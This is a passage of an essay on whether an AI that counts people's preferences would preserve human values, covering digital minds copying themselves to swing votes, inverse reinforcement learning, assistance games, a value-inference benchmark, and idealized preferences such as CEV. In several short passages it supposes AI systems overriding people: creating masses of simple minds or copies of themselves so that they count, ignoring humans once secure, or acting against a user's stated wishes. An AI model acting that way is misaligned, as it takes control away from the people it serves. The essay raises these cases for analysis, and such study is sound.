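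Another commenter's feelings about chickens show why the dispute is hard to settle. This person hated factory farming and would have spent a lot to end it, but would not have minded a future with no chickens. These attitudes are consistent, because someone can care about the chickens that exist without wanting there to be more. An AI that felt this way about humans might treat everyone alive very well and have no wish of its own for another generation. But most living people want there to be one, and the AI would still have to take that into account. In this way, an agent that counts only the preferences of the living could take on concern for people who don't exist yet.

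Christiano's answer also depends on how humans reflect, and other minds may reflect differently. Another participant suggested that an AI with any kindness at all would try to keep that kindness as it changed. Habryka thought it might try and still reach a result that horrified him. He said he had seen people reason their way to the view that only pleasure matters, a process that horrified him but not them.

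### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds could change the numbers very quickly. Suppose the village decides about the harbour by simple majority, with sixty people in favour and forty against. One of the forty, Ingrid, is a digital mind. The night before the vote, she makes thirty copies of herself, all of whom share her opinion.

| How the village counts | For the harbour | Against | Result |
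|---|---:|---:|---|
| One vote each, before the copying | 60 | 40 | Build |
| One vote for every mind | 60 | 70 | Don't build |
| Half a vote for each copy | 60 | 55 | Build |
| One vote for Ingrid and her copies together | 60 | 40 | Build |

Halving the copies' votes saves the harbour only because Ingrid made just thirty copies. If she makes $n$ copies and each one's vote has weight $v$, her side wins when $40 + nv > 60$, or $nv > 20$. At half a vote each, forty-one copies are enough. As long as $v$ is fixed and above zero, she can win by making more copies, and copying may cost very little.

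Giving Ingrid and her copies a single vote between them stops this, and it seems fair on the morning of the vote, when they are nearly identical. But thirty years later, one copy might have gone to sea, another might have a family, and several might have changed their minds about the harbour, yet each would still have 1/31 of a vote. Baum compares denying AIs the vote because they would outnumber humans to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied black people the vote. But Baum also accepts that giving AIs full standing could let them control every decision.

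An AI that counts preferences might also add to the group whose preferences it counts. Moret considers an AI that tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create an enormous number of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy them all, and ignore everyone else. Moret proposes that the AI act only on the wishes of those who exist at the time. New minds would count as soon as they existed, but those already in the group would know this and could refuse to let the AI create them.

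This would stop the AI from choosing its own electorate, at least while the existing members agree with one another, but it might not stop Ingrid. If the rule lets people copy themselves without asking, she can change the majority before anyone objects. If it requires permission, the villagers need to explain why she has to ask when couples can have as many children as they like. The best explanation is probably speed, since a couple can't add thirty voters overnight. But people can also change an electorate slowly. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to influence an AI that follows society's values.

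### Whether those already here come first

Favouring beings who already exist would solve several of these problems fairly well. An agent that did so would disregard the infinitely many possible paperclip makers, and it would not replace people with something it liked better. This also fits most people's belief that killing someone wrongs them, whereas not having a child doesn't wrong the child. Carlsmith, too, is more willing to help strange beings on their own terms when they already share the world with us.

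However, the rule must specify when someone has to be alive to count. If it counts only those alive on the day the AI takes charge, anyone born later will never have a say, and eventually nobody who counts will be left. If it counts whoever is alive at each moment, it favours humans only while they are numerous. An AI could fill a few thousand star systems with copies of itself, then argue that the copies' preferences count because they already exist.

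Very different minds would have some reason to accept a rule that favors existing beings over possible ones. Critch's norm about boundaries protects homes and bodies, which beings who don't exist don't have, so civilizations that agreed on consent would give existing beings a protection that possible ones lack. Any agent considering the rule also exists already, so it might worry that a rule allowing existing beings to be replaced with better ones would one day allow someone to replace it.

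But this worry assumes that the agent minds being replaced. An AI that wants only paperclips would willingly be replaced by a machine that made them faster. Soares's ant queen might be just as willing to replace her drones, and the drones might agree. Humans are attached to particular people and find it natural to put a friend before a more impressive stranger who could have existed instead. A mind without such attachments could accept the rule about boundaries and still see nothing special in a human who already exists.

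It could also accept that existing beings come first simply because they can bargain and fight back, and possible beings can't. That reason, like Gauthier's, would protect humans only while they had some power. Arbital can leave Szilard out partly because he is dead and can't object, and a superintelligence that had secured its position would have almost as little to fear from living people.

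## Finding out what someone prefers

A powerful agent that counted every living person's preferences would still have to work out $u_i$, the term in the sum that measures how well each outcome suits person $i$. Premise 4 of the hopeful reply assumes that the agent gets this right, which is hard even when it considers only one man in the village.

### One man, four answers

Tomas lives with his ten-year-old daughter, Liv. He tells the helper that he wants to be left alone in the evenings, but he spends them playing chess against strangers on his phone, usually until two in the morning. While he plays, he mostly longs for company. When he thinks about his life during a long walk, he concludes that being a good father matters most to him, and he isn't a good one on four hours' sleep.

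A helper that followed Tomas's *stated preference* would keep visitors away. One that followed his *choices* would improve his phone signal, one that followed his *felt desires* would invite the neighbours round, and one that followed his *considered values* might switch off the phone at ten. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. For Tomas, these three differ from one another and from what he says he prefers.

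Each kind of evidence can mislead, because people say things to be polite, choose things out of habit, and have feelings that pass. Considered values seem the safest guide, but they depend on how people reflect. *Correcting preferences for ignorance and error* covers this.

### Working backwards from choices

Most technical work starts from choices, since they are the easiest to record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns a reward. In chess, for example, the reward is known: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a similar method that economists developed independently. Both methods assume that people act to maximize some reward, and both are difficult because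 many rewards would explain the same behaviour.

The method can still work well. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time against things like hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that they choose better options more often, though not always. The most common version in AI is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing option $c$ is

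$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,U(c)\big)$$

where $U(c)$ is how much the person values the option and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect choice.

Suppose Tomas can have cod or herring for breakfast and takes cod 73 per cent of the time. He might value cod more by 1 and have a $\beta$ of 1, or value it more by only 0.5 but choose more carefully, with a $\beta$ of 2. Both explanations fit equally well, because only the product of the two numbers affects his choices. The harbour decision depended on forty people caring twice as strongly as the other sixty, but we couldn't learn that from their choices alone, because the forty might just be choosing more carefully.

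His breakfasts are also consistent with his preferring *herring* by 1 and having a $\beta$ of −1, which would mean he tends to pick what he likes less, though nobody would believe this.

### The same moves, opposite goals

Tomas plays chess with Liv on Sundays, and he loses. Last week he opened sensibly and then put his queen where she could take it. He may have blundered while trying to win, or lost on purpose to please her.

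Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the goal, and a planner $p$, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and irrationality. The behaviour, or policy, is $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any goal at all, some planner connects the two. Here are five accounts of the Sunday game that fit every move:

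| What Tomas wants | How he pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly at first, then with a bad blunder |
| To lose | Badly at first, then with an excellent queen move |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever his goal |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid every move he makes | He always does what he least wants to do |

If he regularly beats strong players at the chess club, he probably lets Liv win, but this assumes that he wants to win at the club. He might want to lose everywhere and be bad at losing except on Sundays. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation can't tell from this alone what the person's goal is. They also apply an earlier result that, whatever an agent does on someone's behalf, the person might have a goal for which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

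The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that treats any goal as $p$ would treat its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. It barely changes the program either. One program scores a win as 1 and picks the move with the highest score. Another scores a win as −1 and picks the lowest. They make the same moves and are about equally long.

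The last three accounts in the table may even be simpler than the sensible ones, because they require only a record of what Tomas does plus a line or two. A sensible account also has to specify which of his moves were mistakes and how bad they were.

One objection is that the shortest description of Tomas's behaviour may include his goals and limitations, because these produce it. A search for the shortest program would then find the true account in the course of finding the silly ones. This is a fair reply to the claim that silly accounts are simpler, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments but don't prove. It is less effective against the reversed account, because the observer would still need to know which part of the program was the goal and whether to give it a plus or a minus sign.

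### What the agent has to assume about people

A machine might learn people's goals and their typical errors together. Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that this too requires assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

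If we assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the most catastrophic misreadings of their preferences. Under that assumption, Tomas can't be trying to lose everywhere, and humanity can't have spent its history trying and failing to starve. But people who are usually competent still blunder and still let their children win, so the assumption doesn't settle which happened on Sunday.

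Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest *resource rationality*, which treats many errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. An agent that assumed this would give more weight to what Tomas decides after long thought than to what he does at two in the morning. It would also expect him to miss a deep threat more often than an obvious one, so the lost queen would look deliberate. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier doubted that anyone could carry out such a programme. They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, though an agent could probably account for limited attention without that assumption.

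Another possibility is to examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. If she wants money, she calls because her cards are likely to win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she calls because she infers from his manner that he has an even better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would know which she wanted. To follow it in her brain, though, the observer would first have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented his manner.

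The full set of assumptions would be long. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Correcting for this would require knowing how large the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People don't fully agree on such assumptions either. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people assess their own values differently when the questions are in a different order.

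So the principle "give others what they want" is thin only if the agent already has a way of telling what they want. It could get one by following another short rule, which is to interpret people as they interpret one another. Tomas's neighbours would agree at once that he lets Liv win, and an agent could learn to predict such judgements as it learns to predict anything else people do. That looks like the best solution available, though it again imports something from humans, this time their way of interpreting each other. But the agent would have to accept the rule first. A mind that had developed respect for others independently would have its own way of interpreting them, and no obvious reason to prefer the villagers' way.

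### Machines that stay uncertain about the goal

A designer can also keep the machine uncertain about what a person prefers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a design that researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, represented by a parameter $\theta$ that only she knows. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should aim for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of $\theta$ and revises them as she acts. It therefore has reason to ask questions and accept corrections, and she has reason to teach it.

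In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking all values equally likely. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ was above a half, guess 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a human who knows that a robot is watching should often choose something slightly worse so that the robot understands what she prefers.

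For a long time, researchers could solve such games only in tiny worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan for the house, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. With a simulated player, it cut the player's actions from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house they finished rose from 71 to 80 per cent. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

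The robot's uncertainty is only as good as its model of the human. It revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

and $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that a person with goal $\theta$ would take action $a$, is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner under another name. Suppose a robot first thinks it equally likely that Tomas wants to win or to lose on Sundays. It assumes that an adult who tries to beat Liv fails one time in ten, and that one who tries to lose succeeds nine times in ten. After three losses, it puts the odds at 729 to 1 that he wants to lose. But if Liv is very good, and would beat him eight times in ten however hard he tried, the correct odds are only about 1.4 to 1. The robot has become almost certain on very little evidence, and will no longer see much point in asking him. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the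 general point that what a robot should learn from one action depends on the human's whole way of acting.

The original design also assumes that $\theta$ never changes and that the human knows it. A Minecraft player with a plan for a house nearly fits these assumptions, but Tomas doesn't. Later work relaxes some of the design's assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated rounds in which the human's private goal can change. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers several humans, who may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a robot can be unsure which utility function a person has while still assuming that the person has one.

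### What language models pick up from examples

Today's AI systems already guess what users want from a few examples. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what they infer when the examples fit two explanations. It gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and who all happen to practise family medicine. A good assistant would look for other doctors who explain the options rather than for more family doctors.

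In the test, a language model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user in which the preferred value always appears with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is just and uses informal language. The researchers then swap the features, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose the harmless, informal agent or the just, formal one. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would give 0.5.

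The average over nine models was 0.30. In a follow-up, the researchers also asked the models to reason step by step, or told them outright to go by the deeper value:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
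| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Results depended more on the value involved. Models followed tradition about half the time, but did worst on keeping faith and self-improvement.

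The low scores under the standard prompt aren't necessarily errors, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly. Someone who has chosen formal language forty times may simply like it. The last column is more worrying, because there the models knew which explanation to use and still scored below chance. They did well when the researchers named the values in each option, so they seem to have trouble spotting which value a series of choices has in common. People matched options to named values with 98 per cent accuracy in one check, but in those checks they didn't have to work out the value from examples, as the models did, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of a human reader.

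Ashkinaze and colleagues last revised the paper in January 2026, but all nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Other work suggests that training can help. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes models that learn to write down their guesses about a user's preferences in plain language, for other models to use. The method helped most when the user's intent was subtle.

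### Whether preferences are the right thing to read

Some critics think an agent could read preferences perfectly and still miss what matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. If the agent knows only that Tomas prefers the club to the pub, it can't tell whether he would like a new café. It would need to know whether he goes to the club for the chess, the quiet or the walk home.

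Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people always have a preference between two options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is likely to be poor and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred euros on one side would settle her choice, and it doesn't. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or give them equal value, so it misrepresents her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model her as evaluating the options by several distinct values, weighing those values against one another where possible, and then deciding.

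*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) adds that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, including addiction, social pressure and fads. A woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of what people will think. Economists try to correct for this, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction or by asking what people would want with full information. But someone has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and they can't work that out from the preferences themselves. Even asking people directly requires some prior idea of what values are like. To find out whether Tomas values integrity, the helper has to know to ask about promises that are awkward to keep and truths that are unwelcome.

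Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify in advance what sort of thing can count as a value but leave open which values anyone should hold. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and cares little about living as long as possible. They acknowledge that the proposal is still mostly theoretical.

This criticism of preferences seems right, but it weakens the hopeful reply only a little, because the principle could refer to what people value instead of what they prefer without getting any longer. The filter that Edelman and colleagues propose is a greater concern. It would separate values such as love and responsibility from other signals, including tastes as well as addictions. But much of the detail that the reply hopes to save consists of tastes. Soares's wish that everyone should have ice cream they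 enjoy is entirely about taste, and an agent that kept love but filtered out the liking for vanilla would lose part of what it was supposed to import.

### Understanding people and caring about the right reading

A very capable agent might find most of this easy. Humans work out what their friends want from a few words and a glance, and an agent that had read everything people have written should do better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models already approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, though they found that 2024 models had limited ability to reason with those concepts. A superintelligence could probably predict what Tomas would say if it asked him about his evenings, what he would say a year later, and what Liv would say about both. On this view, the poor scores on the Deep Value Benchmark should improve as the technology does.

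That is probably true, and it removes ignorance as a reason for pessimism. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could already predict everything Tomas would do. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing wants to something in order to predict it from attributing wants to people in order to satisfy them. If the aim is only prediction, as with the thermostat, the attribution succeeds when the predictions do. If the aim is to satisfy people's wants, accurate predictions don't show that the agent has picked the right thing to satisfy. The superintelligence would know all four facts about Tomas's evenings, but which of them it acted on would depend on what it cared about, and by the orthogonality thesis more intelligence wouldn't necessarily change that. If it cared about stated preferences, it would keep the neighbours away even though it knew he was lonely.

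The four readings often agree. Tomas says he wants to live, acts as if he does, feels that he does, and endorses the wish on his long walks, so an agent that followed any of the readings would have a strong reason not to kill him. The readings differ on how he wants to spend his evenings, and most thick values are found at this level of detail.

How an agent came to respect others may also affect what it treats as evidence of their preferences. Critch hopes for agents that respect boundaries. Such agents ask permission, so they would mostly go by what people say. Gauthier's bargainers need to know which terms the other side will accept, so they would naturally look at what people choose. In Sotala's hypothesis, an agent finds other people's predicted pleasure rewarding, so it would tend to go by what it expects them to feel. If an agent that cared about Tomas in this way predicted that he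 would enjoy company, it might fill his house every evening with the visitors he had asked it to keep out.

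## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

Asking Tomas before inviting anyone round would spare him unwanted visitors, but his answer could still rest on a mistake. He might say no because he thinks the neighbours dislike him, when they have wondered for years why he never joins them. A helper that followed his answer would then leave him needlessly lonely. What he would want if he knew the truth seems a better guide.

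An *idealized preference* is what someone would want if they were better informed, more reflective or free of errors, as determined by some stated procedure. An agent that followed idealized preferences could serve people well even when they were confused. But different procedures produce different results, and someone has to choose which one to use.

### Missing facts and conflicting wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Fred is wrong only about where the diamond is, so we can correct him without a view about what he ought to want.

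People can be just as wrong about themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest explained why they preferred that face, mentioning her smile, for example, when the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

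Correcting someone's preferences can take more than facts. Suppose Tomas wants to stop playing chess at eleven, but when eleven comes he wants one more game. He prefers cod to herring, herring to haddock and haddock to cod, so he would have to give up one of these preferences to be consistent. He also enjoys watching a rival lose and wishes he didn't. He could know everything about sleep, fish and his rival and still have all these conflicts. Most people would favor the preference he had when calm over the one he has when excited by the game, but perhaps not if he were deciding whether to propose to someone.

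Carlsmith discusses cases like these in an essay on idealized values, and suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they confuse such cases with ones like Fred's. When we correct a mistake about means, we already know the person's ends, but in the harder cases the procedure has to establish them. Its designer must decide whether calm is better than excitement, whether consistency is worth giving up a wish for, and which feelings count as biases. A thin principle was supposed to avoid such disputed values.

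Like the filter that Edelman and colleagues propose, correction might also remove people's tastes. Muehlhauser and Helm list simpler values as a possible advantage of idealization, and they wonder whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular ice cream. An agent that idealized people until they stopped caring about ice cream would give them a future without any and think it had respected their wishes.

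### Full information and ideal advisers

Philosophers have mostly tried to correct preferences by supplying information. John Stuart Mill thought the better of two pleasures was the one that people who had experienced both would prefer. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts. Tomas's wish to avoid the neighbours would probably fade once he took in that they liked him, but his love for Liv would probably survive anything he learned.

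The test uses only facts and logic, so even a mind with no human tastes could apply it. But picturing facts vividly can change a desire without correcting a mistake. If Tomas kept picturing the inside of a cod's gut, he might stop wanting to eat cod, though it is hard to see what he had been wrong about.

Someone who knows everything also has different needs from someone who doesn't. A fully informed Tomas with chest pains would not want to see a doctor, because he would already know what was wrong. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton therefore proposed going by what a person's informed self would want the *actual* person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

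The philosopher Michael Smith makes a similar point with a squash player who has just lost badly and is angry enough to hit his opponent. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the real player to leave the court. Smith also held, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that when we talk about reasons we assume that fully rational people would all agree on what to do in a given situation. If they would, anyone's fully rational self would give an agent the same advice. But this assumption may be false even if we all make it.

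An adviser also has to consider what the person can understand. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can't reasonably want me to want something unless I could come to want it rationally. Its recommendations therefore depend on what it could reliably communicate to me. An adviser might know that Tomas would love medieval choral music but be unable to explain why, because he has never heard any. The adviser might first have to send him to a concert.

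Another worry is that the adviser may no longer care about the same things as the person. Norlin (1995) explains this objection, which comes from the philosopher Connie Rosati, in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Suppose a man freely tells his friends about their faults. To know how much this hurts them, his adviser has to feel for them. But if the man lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to him, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that a chocolate-loving version of himself would choose.

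Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what moves them. If the blunt man would like to be kinder, his adviser speaks for something he already wants. This is a good answer for people who have such ideals, but if the man is content to be as he is, an agent that followed his adviser would be imposing someone else's sympathy on him.

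### How CEV extrapolates

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, combines several corrections. The AI would act where people's wishes agreed under these conditions:

- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
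- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the idea, so the AI wouldn't treat the killing as something he really wants.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* People's views develop in company, so the AI shouldn't extrapolate each person as if they had made all their decisions alone in a padded cell.

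Yudkowsky says three things should make the AI cautious. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as when someone's later wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only when you don't have one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, all three weaken the case for action more than the case for prevention. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demotes the rules about how much agreement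 the AI needs, because they might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design.

Yudkowsky is much stricter about humans. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in each other's lives. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. An AI might extrapolate more reliably, but its greater power would make its mistakes worse.

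This caution gives CEV a way to handle idealized selves who disagree. The same post describes an AI that combines the states people might reach after reflection and looks for what has the most coherent support among them. The overlap is unlikely to include chamber music or a particular cove. But Yudkowsky would rather the AI choose a few background rules that people could understand than manage their lives in detail. Under such rules, most thick values would survive because people would keep pursuing them.

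### Whether anyone could compare all the lives

Full-information theories assume that one adviser can know what every option would be like. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. If Tomas could spend his life as a village fisherman or as a travelling chess professional, for example, his adviser would have to rank the two lives.

The adviser could study descriptions of both lives. But some things may be impossible to know without experiencing them, and a description of forty years at sea may leave these out. The adviser could instead live the two lives in turn, but then the first would affect how the adviser experienced the second. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Someone who had already experienced many of them could no longer find out what one would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

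Forgetting each life before starting the next would solve that problem, but the adviser might then judge fishing best while living as a fisherman and chess best while living as a professional chess player. These judgements come from different points of view, and there may be no neutral point of view from which to combine them.

Rosati thinks no single personality could fully appreciate very different lives. Norlin explains that it's easy to work out what a fully informed person would choose between peach and liquorice ice cream, because eating either leaves their tastes as they were. Someone who chooses between a life of close attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have a character too changeable to prefer either. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible,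 and that the objection applies only to theories that require *all* the information. A theory could instead require only what the person is able to know.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and collects replies to it. Some philosophers hold that an adviser could know enough about a life without having lived it. Others accept that the ranking will be rough, as everyday judgements are. One commenter objected that it is easy to rank a day spent reading a good book above a day of beatings by angry baboons. Gwern answered that being able to rank an easy case doesn't show that anyone can rank every case.

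That is correct, but an agent trying to help Tomas needs only a fair idea of the few lives open to him, not a ranking of every possible life. Sobel's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a definition of what is good for someone than to a practical rule, though such a rule leaves open how much the adviser should know and who decides.

### Why correct attitudes at all

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If a thing is good for someone because they want it, as subjectivists hold, why correct their wants?

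*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out Enoch's argument, which compares correcting wants to replacing a watch's battery. People replace the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery could make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Likewise, if wants create value, there seems to be nothing for uncorrected wants to be wrong about. Someone who still corrects them is apparently trying to reach answers they already believe on other grounds.

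Sobel replies that there is something to be wrong about, namely what the options are like. A woman may long to marry her school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Her desire is for the marriage she imagines, which nobody can offer her. Tasters who want to find their favourite ice cream rinse their mouths between flavours, and they can see the point of this without any idea which flavour will win. (Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.)

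The reply seems right but limited. It gives a helper reason to show Tomas what an evening with the neighbours would be like, but not to make him calmer, kinder or more consistent, except where he needs these qualities to see his options clearly. A mind that had adopted only the rule "give others what they want" could follow Sobel's reasoning and hand Fred box B, but the rule gives it no reason to put Tomas's wish to be a better man above his wish for another game.

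### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Tomas inherits 10,000 euros and decides to divide it between his daughter, Liv, and a hospital in a poor country. He would currently give 5,000 to each, but he is about to hear two arguments. According to the *impartial argument*, a stranger's child matters as much as his own, and his feeling that Liv matters more is a bias left over from evolution. According to the *argument from love*, people learn to care about anyone at all by loving particular people, so a theory that tells a father to treat his daughter as one child among millions must contain a mistake.

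Each argument shifts 3,000 euros if it convinces him, and whether it does depends on what he already thinks. The impartial argument convinces him only if he would give Liv 6,000 or less, because if he were more attached to her, he would reject a premise to avoid the conclusion. The argument from love convinces him only if he would give her 4,000 or more, because if he were less attached, he would hear it as an excuse for favouritism.

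| Liv's share | At the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Impartial argument first | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Argument from love first | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Both versions of Tomas know the same facts and have heard the same arguments, and neither contradicts himself. If they go through the arguments again, their disagreement grows, and one gives Liv nothing while the other gives her everything. The average of the two results in the table is 5,000, the amount Tomas chose before he thought about it.

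The order in which someone receives evidence about facts shouldn't affect their conclusion. Suppose Tomas thinks the odds are 1 to 2 that the neighbours like him. A friendly wave is three times as likely if they do, and a separate invitation to supper is four times as likely. By Bayes' rule he multiplies the odds by 3 and by 4, which makes them 6 to 1 in either order. If the order mattered, he would have made a mistake. No such rule covers the money, because the first argument he hears changes the standard he uses to judge the second.

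Tomas could work through the arguments in both orders before deciding, so that the result didn't depend on which book happened to be on the table. He would learn that he could become either man, but he still wouldn't know which one to become.

### Idealized selves with nothing to choose between them

Carlsmith thinks this could happen on a much larger scale. To have anything like full information, a person would need a mind far beyond any human's, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines and computes something he has no concept for. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him that would be a terrible mistake.

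On the view Carlsmith is examining, things are valuable for him *because* his idealized self favours them, not because that self knows independent facts about value. Giving him the same information in other ways might produce other vast beings with different preferences, and no further fact would show whose preferences determine what is valuable for him. He also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards, so it is unclear whether an idealized altruist should have read it.

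The disagreement has limits. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely regard wanting either as a mistake. An agent could likewise be fairly sure that almost every idealized Tomas would want Liv to be alive and well, but much less sure what any of them would do with his evenings.

Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but that at some points they must choose what to value, because nothing has settled it yet. A powerful agent might extrapolate badly, but if Carlsmith is right, there is also the difficulty that some of the answers it is looking for don't exist until Tomas makes a choice.

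### Whether reflection would bring people together

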